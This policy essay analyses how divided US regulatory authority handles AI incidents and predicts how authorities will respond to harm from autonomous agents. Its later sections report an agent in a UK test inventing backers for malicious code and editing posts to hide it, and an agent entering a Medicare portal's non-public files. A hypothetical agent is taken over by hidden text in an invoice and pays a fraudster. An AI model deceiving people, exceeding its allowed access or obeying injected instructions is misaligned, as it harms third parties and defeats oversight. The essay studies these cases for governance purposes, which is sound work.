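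Suppose each agency has a 30% chance of missing an incident, independently of the others. Two agencies would both miss 9% of incidents (0.3 × 0.3), and three would all miss 2.7%. Each extra agency costs about the same but cuts the share of incidents that every agency misses by 70%.

This works only if the agencies fail independently. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) notes that duplication helps most when errors are not correlated. In the Cruise case the errors were correlated, because every agency that met the company on October 3 depended on it for the video. Suppose a company hides the key fact from every agency in 20% of incidents, and each agency independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each agency still misses 30% overall, but three agencies together miss just over 20%, compared with 2.7% if they failed independently. Adding a fourth agency would hardly lower that rate, but a second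 source of information could lower it a great deal.

Landau also argued that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The Cruise case supports this, since the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. So does the robocall case, where the FCC's fine and the voters' lawsuit survived the failed prosecution.

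### Buzbee and Gersen on inaction

The legal scholar William Buzbee is less optimistic about having many regulators. He argues that when many authorities could address a problem, each has less reason to take it on, so even a widely recognized harm may get no response. He calls this a "regulatory commons", after the idea that people neglect or overuse a resource that nobody owns.

Deepfake payment fraud fits his theory best, because each authority deals with only one part of the payment. The sepsis model also fits, since several bodies had some influence over it. But the robocall had at least as many potential regulators and drew one of the fastest responses, so the number of authorities predicts little by itself. The robocall had a famous victim, an identifiable caller and a law that was easy to apply, so an authority that acted could expect results and credit.

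Gersen separates "overlapping" jurisdiction, where two agencies have power over the same field, from "underlapping" jurisdiction, where neither does. He considers the two closely related, because a vague statute can leave it unclear whether both agencies have authority or neither does. Congress might even want this uncertainty, because agencies may then develop expertise and compete for jurisdiction.

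These cases show little sign of such a race among federal agencies. The FDA did not hurry to claim authority over the sepsis model or general-purpose chatbots. Gersen anticipates this too, noting that the FDA denied for years that it had power over tobacco before claiming it. He also discusses a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, in which agencies that share a task may each do less and rely on the other. State attorneys general look more competitive. Florida advertised its suit against OpenAI as the first by a state, and eight others followed within five months.

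### Freeman and Rossi on coordination

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, think that "redundancy" is a misleading word, because agencies that seem to duplicate each other often have different expertise and remedies. They distinguish four arrangements, and most of them appear in the seven cases:

- agencies with essentially the same function, such as the authorities that could all pursue illegal robocalls;
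- agencies with related roles over different products, such as the SEC and CFTC;
- agencies with different missions that must cooperate on some tasks, as bank supervisors and the FBI do on payment fraud;
- agencies that must all approve an activity, as the DMV and CPUC must for paid driverless rides in California.

They recommend that agencies coordinate through consultation, written agreements and joint rules. They accept that merging agencies sometimes makes sense but think it is rarely feasible, partly because congressional committees do not like to give up the agencies they oversee. In 2008 the Treasury proposed merging the SEC and the CFTC. Congress kept both and in 2010 created a council to watch for risks across the financial system.

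Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, agrees that the problem is fundamental and sees the choice between combining and separating decisions as permanent. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, add that overlap and coordination are separate choices. For example, the SEC and CFTC oversaw mostly distinct markets but investigated the flash crash together, while the Cruise regulators had overlapping interests in the same car but did not share a basic fact on the day they could have.

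Freeman and Rossi are right about both of those cases. If NHTSA had been required to pass the video to the DMV, California could have had ten more days to act. But Freeman and Rossi also expect coordination to "plug gaps", and the table offers less support for that. Better coordination could not have made an ordinary chatbot a medical device or brought the Hugging Face attack within California's reporting law. Gersen observed that scholars had given underlap relatively little attention. It deserves more for AI, because unclear or missing authority was the main obstacle in the sepsis model, chatbot and Hugging Face cases.

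### A study of 962 incidents

A larger collection of cases can test some of these impressions. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly media reports about harm or near harm involving AI. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025. For each incident, they recorded whether the developer and deployer were known, whether the two were the same organization, and who suffered the harm. They then closely read the reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one "response".

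The editors meant to tag official statements by the companies responsible, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Most of the others described indirect comments by companies or reactions from victims, legislators and other people. One indirect comment was Epic's reply that hospitals could tailor the sepsis model. Richards and colleagues treat this reply as an example of shifting blame.

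Having an identifiable company to hold responsible did not make a response more likely:

| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organization | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4% of incidents in the first row had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. Deepfakes accounted for 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because they had nobody to hold responsible. In one case, fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school led to a police investigation and proposals for state and federal laws.

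The comparison is weak, however, because the editors began tagging responses in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, and older incidents may have been less likely to be tagged. The database also counts both a parent's campaign and a company's apology as responses, although only the apology comes from someone responsible for the harm.

The study also found tentative evidence that organizations get more substantial responses than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organization. When users did get more from a large technology company, it was often because an existing trading or data law applied. The seven cases show a similar difference. Attorneys general demanded answers within weeks in the case of Hugging Face, a well-known company, while patients affected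 by the sepsis model had no comparable advocate.

That agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the database and the seven cases share a bias toward incidents that made the news. The database also relies almost entirely on English-language media, and a few editors submitted hundreds of reports each. One said they stopped adding articles on an incident when nothing new was appearing or they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues therefore do not claim that their percentages describe AI harm in general. Their figures also do not measure how well US regulators perform, because they cover responses of every kind across many countries.

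### What seven cases cannot show

All seven cases are incidents that somebody noticed. The sepsis model might have escaped attention without the Michigan researchers, and other failing systems may have nobody studying them. The cases also exclude successful regulation, because an agency that keeps a dangerous product off the market leaves no incident to study. They therefore cannot show how often US authorities miss or prevent AI harm.

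The cases also cannot show that divided authority caused the failures. That would require comparing similar incidents, some under one regulator and some under several. Knight Capital and the flash crash come closest, since the SEC handled Knight alone while the flash crash involved more than one regulator. But Knight's error began inside one company and was much easier to trace. A single regulator for shares and futures would still have had to work out what caused the flash crash on May 6, 2010.

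The four patterns also come from the same cases used to test them, so some of the fit may be chance. The Arup fraud happened outside US jurisdiction, and the suits over chatbots and Hugging Face are still pending. One large penalty against OpenAI for how it ran its tests would change the comparison between words and conduct.

Robotaxis may offer a better test because companies run similar cars in several states and California splits its permits between two agencies. Researchers could compare how quickly authorities in each state learn of similar failures and restrict the cars, though they would have to account for differences in traffic, reporting rules and miles driven.

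## What the cases predict for incidents caused by autonomous agents

Only one of the seven cases, the attack on Hugging Face, involved autonomous agents, and it began inside a company's own tests. Households and businesses now let agents read their email, pay their bills and place orders, so later incidents will probably involve ordinary accounts and several industries at once. The earlier cases give some idea of how US authorities will respond, which is most useful when stated as testable predictions.

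### What agents change

US law mostly classifies software by its function, but an agent pursues a goal with whatever tools its user has connected. A single task can fall under securities, banking and health law within a few minutes. Each step can look normal to the company that handles it, and a regulator that supervises one step sees only part of what happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) recommends describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory that led to the harm.

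Control over an agent is also divided. One company builds the model, a second turns it into a product, and a customer decides what it may access. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem in *Regulating AI Agents* and argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows. Anthropic has described four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, so knowledge of the model and the tests was split between the two. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

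Users can also lead an agent into bad decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and a later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. It would be hard to say whether the model, the setup or the journalists caused that loss.

When an autonomous agent causes an incident, often nobody intended the harmful step. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the security policy think tank CNAS, predicts more incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which no human directed. Laws that depend on intent, such as the hacking statute and the ban on spoofing, become harder to use in such cases, but rules that require certain controls or forbid misleading claims work as before.

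Several agents can also cause harm that none would have caused alone. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination. In that case, each seller could truthfully report that its own software had worked.

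### Five predictions

The predictions cover the first ten incidents to become public after December 5, 2026, in which an autonomous agent harms someone other than its developer and a US authority has jurisdiction over at least one company involved. Each prediction except the one on fines has a one-year deadline, counted from the day the incident becomes public.

| Subject | Prediction | Earlier pattern | What would refute it |
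|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | In at least eight of the ten, an authority first hears from a victim, a journalist, a researcher or a company that had no duty to report | Five of the seven cases, all but the flash crash and Cruise | Three or more first reach an authority through its own monitoring or a required report |
| First formal step | The FTC or a state attorney general takes it in most incidents that lead to one | Chatbots, Hugging Face | Sector regulators take it in half or more |
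| Fines | At least three of the first five fines are for a false statement, a bad record or a missing report | Cruise, Lingo | Three or more are for how a company built, tested or supervised its agent |
| Full account | If an incident crosses two or more regulated activities, no authority publishes an account of every step | Cruise, deepfake payments | One such account |
| Loss | In most incidents with a financial loss, victims recover less than half of it | Arup, the robocall voters | Victims recover half or more in at least half of these incidents |

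The first threshold is unlikely to be met by chance. If half of all agent incidents reached authorities through monitoring or required reports, the probability of eight or more exceptions in ten would be about 5% (56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). This assumes the incidents are independent, which they may not be, since one developer was behind several of the 2026 incidents.

The prediction that regulators won't produce a full account of an incident is the easiest to refute, and the SEC and CFTC's joint report on the flash crash already contradicts it. But the two agencies had a joint committee, both could demand trading records, and the fall in prices was public. Regulators would have none of these advantages if an autonomous agent caused an incident while carrying out a task that involved a bank, a broker and a pharmacy.

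The prediction about losses is also far from certain. It rests on the guess that agents will more often harm people who have no lawyer and no bargaining power. Knight Capital paid for most of its own mistake, and Cruise settled with the pedestrian for millions of dollars.

### An invented example: the false invoice

Ruth, a hypothetical retired teacher in Albany, New York, pays $20 a month for a household agent, which a small company sells and runs on a large developer's model. She has connected it to her email, bank, brokerage and pharmacy accounts and told it to pay her bills and keep her spending down.

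An email arrives with a $40,000 invoice that appears to come from the roofer who worked on Ruth's house last spring. The email threatens a lawsuit on Friday. Ruth has $6,000 in the bank, so the agent sells $34,000 of her shares. When the money arrives, the agent sends $40,000 to the account on the invoice. To rebuild her balance, it cancels the renewal of a heart medicine that costs $300 a month. Ruth finds out at the pharmacy nine days later.

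| Step | Who could act | What they would see | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | FBI, FTC | Ruth's complaint, if she files one | The fraudster, if anyone finds him |
| Share sale | SEC and FINRA, over the broker | A valid order at the market price | Ruth, about $2,100 in tax |
| Payment | CFPB and bank supervisors | A transfer made with Ruth's own login | Ruth, $40,000 less anything the banks recover |
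| Canceled renewal | State pharmacy regulators, over the pharmacy | A routine cancellation | Ruth, and her health insurer if she falls ill |
| Sale of the agent | FTC, New York attorney general | Advertisements and complaints | The seller, if it loses or settles a case |

The tax figure assumes that Ruth had paid $20,000 for the shares and owes 15% of her $14,000 gain.

The broker has done nothing wrong. The market access rule requires controls against erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, and a customer's order to sell $34,000 of her own shares would pass both. The SEC could ask whether the company that sells the agent is an unregistered investment adviser, since customers pay it for software that decides when to sell. The company would answer that its agent pays bills and does not evaluate shares.

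Regulation E limits Ruth's loss from the payment only if someone acted without her authority, and she gave the agent her login so that it could pay people. But if the invoice also contained hidden text that took over the agent and ordered the transfer, Ruth could argue that the fraudster made the payment himself, much as if he had stolen her password. Whether she or the bank loses the $40,000 might depend on whether the fraudster lied to the agent or took control of it, and the bank's records would look the same in both cases.

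No regulator has clear authority over the canceled prescription. The agent's seller makes no medical claims, so the agent is probably not a medical device. The pharmacy followed an instruction from the patient's account.

That leaves the two general enforcers, the FTC and New York's attorney general. If the seller advertised that its agent "checks every bill", either could call the claim deceptive. A state law signed in March 2026 concerns the attorney general's power over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8811*, 2026). If the seller promised nothing, either enforcer would have to argue that the product was unfair, which is difficult with one victim.

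Ruth could sue the seller herself, but its terms of service may limit her claim to the $240 in fees she has paid for a year. Product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses. If she fell ill without her medicine, she might have a better claim for the illness than for the $40,000, provided a court treated the agent as a product.

Only the seller's log would show the invoice, the sale, the payment and the cancellation in order. None of the authorities in the table would receive that log automatically, and most would have no reason to ask for it.

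### The UK test incident

The predictions come from the seven cases, so those cases cannot test them. A July 2026 incident outside the seven offers a partial check. It happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models before and after release.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organizations a total of 19 times. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub,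 the code-sharing site. Most of the activity came from that one agent's sustained effort.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to vouch for the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change.

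AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It had no monitoring specifically for the test. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI later notified GitHub and other affected parties, and it planned an outside review with METR, which also took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

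The evidence for the prediction about first notice is mixed. A government body, AISI, discovered the incident through its own monitoring, which should be rare if the prediction is right. But AISI was monitoring its own computers, as any company might, and it has no power to punish anyone. GitHub learned of the agents' activity from AISI. The public challenge to the code shows that outsiders had also grown suspicious, although none is known to have alerted an authority.

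AISI also published its explanation of the incident quickly, by September 7, less than six weeks after the alert. This suggests that the main obstacle to a full account is access to the logs, which AISI already had. It does not refute the prediction about a full account, because the incident did not cross several regulated industries.

The other predictions remain untested. No authority is known to have fined anyone or brought a case. AISI found no real-world harm, so there was no large loss to recover, although the maintainer and GitHub spent time on a problem neither had caused.

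Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the agents' behavior "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions are a fair reason not to expect such behavior at the same rate from products on sale. But they do not fully explain it, because some agents attacked real targets even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI (2026) has since examined how alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, contributed to the incident.

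The case also shows how a law that applies only to developers could miss incidents. Anthropic built the model, but AISI chose the settings and ran it. A reporting duty on Anthropic alone would have worked only if AISI had told Anthropic what happened.

### The Australian Medicare portal

A second incident took longer to become public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that the agent had been working on a health research task.

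*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on the *Guardian* and OpenAI's own account, dates the access to June 18. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. The agency that received the email did not inform Australia's cyber intelligence service until September 15. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (headline of Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI to*, 2026).

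Here the company running the agent gave the first notice, which fits the first prediction. Notice came 84 days after the access. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of finding the access, notice would still have taken about 60 days, because the company took roughly two months to notice it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who argued that mandatory reporting needs to come with oversight of what agents do while they run.

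### Reporting laws in New York and Illinois

From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends these reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

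New York's deadline is much shorter than the 15 days in California's SB 53, but its definition of a critical safety incident has the same high threshold. Neither the AISI incident nor Ruth's loss would meet it. AISI found no resulting injury, and the agent used deception against a software maintainer, whereas the definition covers only deception of the model's developer. Ruth lost $40,000, far less than the $1 billion in damage that would count as catastrophic.

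If the same invoice fooled the agents of 30,000 households and caused $1.2 billion in total losses, the developer could still argue that these were 30,000 separate incidents, because the law counts damage "arising from a single incident". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a comparison of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. Neither requires reports of near misses.

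Two features of New York's law are more promising. First, members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report, although the office is required to review only those from developers. Second, the office may pass reports on to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. But it doesn't have to share any of them, so the Cruise problem, in which one agency had the video and another did not, could recur.

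Illinois's law, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, avoids part of that problem. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor who checks a company's controls might find unmonitored tests like OpenAI's before they cause an incident, whereas an incident report comes only afterward.

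Both states' penalties fit the prediction about fines. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. Only the last ground concerns how the company handles its models, and the company writes the framework. A fine for not following it would count against the prediction.

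### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm but splits incident reports among more recipients. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, generally to national authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies from August 2, 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office instead, as do companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

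If Ruth lived in Paris, her agent would probably not be high-risk, because that category depends on listed uses such as education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues confirm that an agent can be an AI system under the act without being a high-risk one. If it were high-risk, its seller would report on the agent to a French authority, and the model's developer might report on the model to the AI Office.

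The draft guidelines for Article 73 had the same limitation. Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected in January 2026 that the draft assumed each incident would involve one system and one occurrence, and that it gave users and researchers no structured way to report. Evidence may also be lost, because the act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that someone plants gradually in an agent's memory.

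Nearly all of these laws have the same weakness, which is that they require a company to report only its own part of an incident. New York's law requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". A bank reports suspicious transactions, a device maker reports injuries linked to its device, and Cruise had to report its own car's crash. This works when one product causes one harm, but in Ruth's case the broker, the bank and the pharmacy have nothing unusual to report, and the only company that could connect the steps has no duty to do so.

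### A shared federal channel

A single federal reporting system could collect the information about an incident in one place. A company, a victim or a researcher would file one report, and the system would send it to every agency that might have an interest. Notice to one agency would count as notice to the others. If states could have joined such a system, the California DMV would have received NHTSA's copy of the Cruise crash video the day after the crash.

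*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, supports reporting of harm from AI systems in use. It argues that existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers over AI, and that comparing the reports with regulators' existing powers would show where new authority is needed. For gaps in authority, the second benefit may be larger. Nobody knows how many cases like Ruth's there are, because no agency has a reason to count them.

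To fix the weakness in current laws, the form would have to cover more than the reporter's own product. It should record which other companies' systems the agent used, which accounts it accessed and which other agents it communicated with. Pustozerova and colleagues would also include the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy. They report experts' concerns that such reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. Names and dates may be enough at first, while the company keeps the full logs under an order to preserve them.

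Congress would have to create the reporting duty, because no statute authorized the federal task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October. New York has prepared for a federal system by allowing its office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, as long as the developer sends the state a copy of the report.

The UK may have rules for reporting such incidents before the US does. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to a pending cybersecurity bill that would cover reports of "serious incidents and near misses", according to Muncaster. Including near misses matters for agents because a law limited to actual damage would not cover the July attempt on the software project, which failed because one person read the code carefully.

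### An investigation board modeled on aviation

After an incident is reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, does this and recommends changes. It can subpoena evidence, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. By law, its accident reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

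A similar board for AI would make the most difference to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. With subpoena power, it could have examined the periods and questions that OpenAI left out of the outside researchers' scope. It could also have traced the agents' activity through Hugging Face and the other services they used, without waiting to settle which regulator was responsible. It would therefore be the most likely way to disprove the prediction that no authority will publish a full account.

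A national board would do little for Ruth, because it would not investigate a single $40,000 fraud. It would have to choose which incidents to investigate. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. A board might investigate the few most serious incidents and a sample of near misses. If enough reports described the same false invoice, the board could examine them together.

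The comparison with aviation has limits. Planes of one model are nearly identical, so a finding about one applies to all. An AI developer may have replaced a model by the time a report on it appears. The NTSB also works alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, which can turn the NTSB's recommendations into binding rules. An AI board's recommendations would go to the same divided agencies, and there might be no agency to receive recommendations about a developer's private tests.

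### A lead agency or a joint paper

A less demanding option is to name a lead agency for each incident to gather what the others know and publish one account. This would suit cases like Cruise, in which several agencies have power but none has all the facts. In Ruth's case, the FTC could lead and ask the banking and securities regulators for their parts of the account. But leading would not give an agency any new jurisdiction, so the gap in jurisdiction over the prescription would remain.

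A single AI law could still leave enforcement divided. The EU has such a law, but its AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents complicate this division of work and could delay action.

Britain's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications have tried the mildest form of coordination, a joint paper on AI agents published through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Such a paper can help a company that would otherwise have to consult four regulators about one agent, but like a memorandum of understanding, it does not change anyone's legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found the same reliance on non-binding measures in the 20 jurisdictions they studied, where only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

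### Clearer liability

For Ruth, a rule about who pays would matter more than any of these reforms. Suppose state law made the agent's seller liable for any payment above $1,000 to a new payee unless the customer had confirmed it. The seller would either add a confirmation screen, which costs almost nothing, or insure against the loss. With the screen, Ruth would have seen the $40,000 invoice before the money left. Because the seller's liability would depend on the missing confirmation, she would not have to prove that anyone had intended harm or explain why the agent paid the invoice.

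The rule would make agents less convenient, and some customers would approve every request without reading it. The seller would also have to pay even if the developer's model was at fault, and would need a contract or a legal right to recover the money from the developer. A small seller may not be able to pay. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several business insurers want to exclude some AI risks from their policies. If they do, a victim could have a valid claim against a company that doesn't have the money to pay it.

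The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published safety documents. Developers rarely intend the harm an autonomous agent causes, so a victim would usually have to prove recklessness. The protection might encourage companies to publish more, but it would weaken their financial incentive to run tests safely.

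### Federal limits on state laws

A White House executive order is intended to limit the effect of the state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Government Technology reported that states that do not comply risk losing broadband money that Congress had already approved.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Either the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override it. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws despite the pressure. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed his state's law in July, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

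There is a reasonable case for one national rule, because developers release the same model everywhere and three states already have different reporting deadlines and recipients. But removing the state laws without a federal duty to replace them would leave authorities even more dependent on victims and journalists to learn of incidents. Removing them would have less effect on who acts first, because the attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on ordinary consumer and injury law, which the order's opposition to AI laws does not directly affect. The threat to funding could still make some states more cautious.

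### The case against new bodies

The strongest argument against a new agency or board is that existing precautions would have been enough. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 7 statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) wrote that established security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. All of them arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. If companies and governments already know how to contain their agents, applying that knowledge is more important than adding another investigator.

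New bodies also take years to build and would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Companies would have another agency to report to, and disputes over jurisdiction would involve another party. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators may be able to handle many harms, which supports trying the cheaper changes first. The UK has largely taken this approach. It put £115 million into two programs, one on biological risks from AI and one to build a government team for incidents involving agents, but left most of the work with its existing cybersecurity bodies.

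This argument is convincing for a lead agency with a large staff but weaker for a small investigation board. Narayan also noted in the statement that the organizations the agents reached had met the security standards in their own countries, so meeting those standards did not protect them. The failed precautions belonged to the companies and the institute running the agents, and each learned of the failure late. Someone outside has to check those precautions. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require from 2028 could do it without a new federal body, although the audits will cover only compliance with that state's law, and only at the largest developers.
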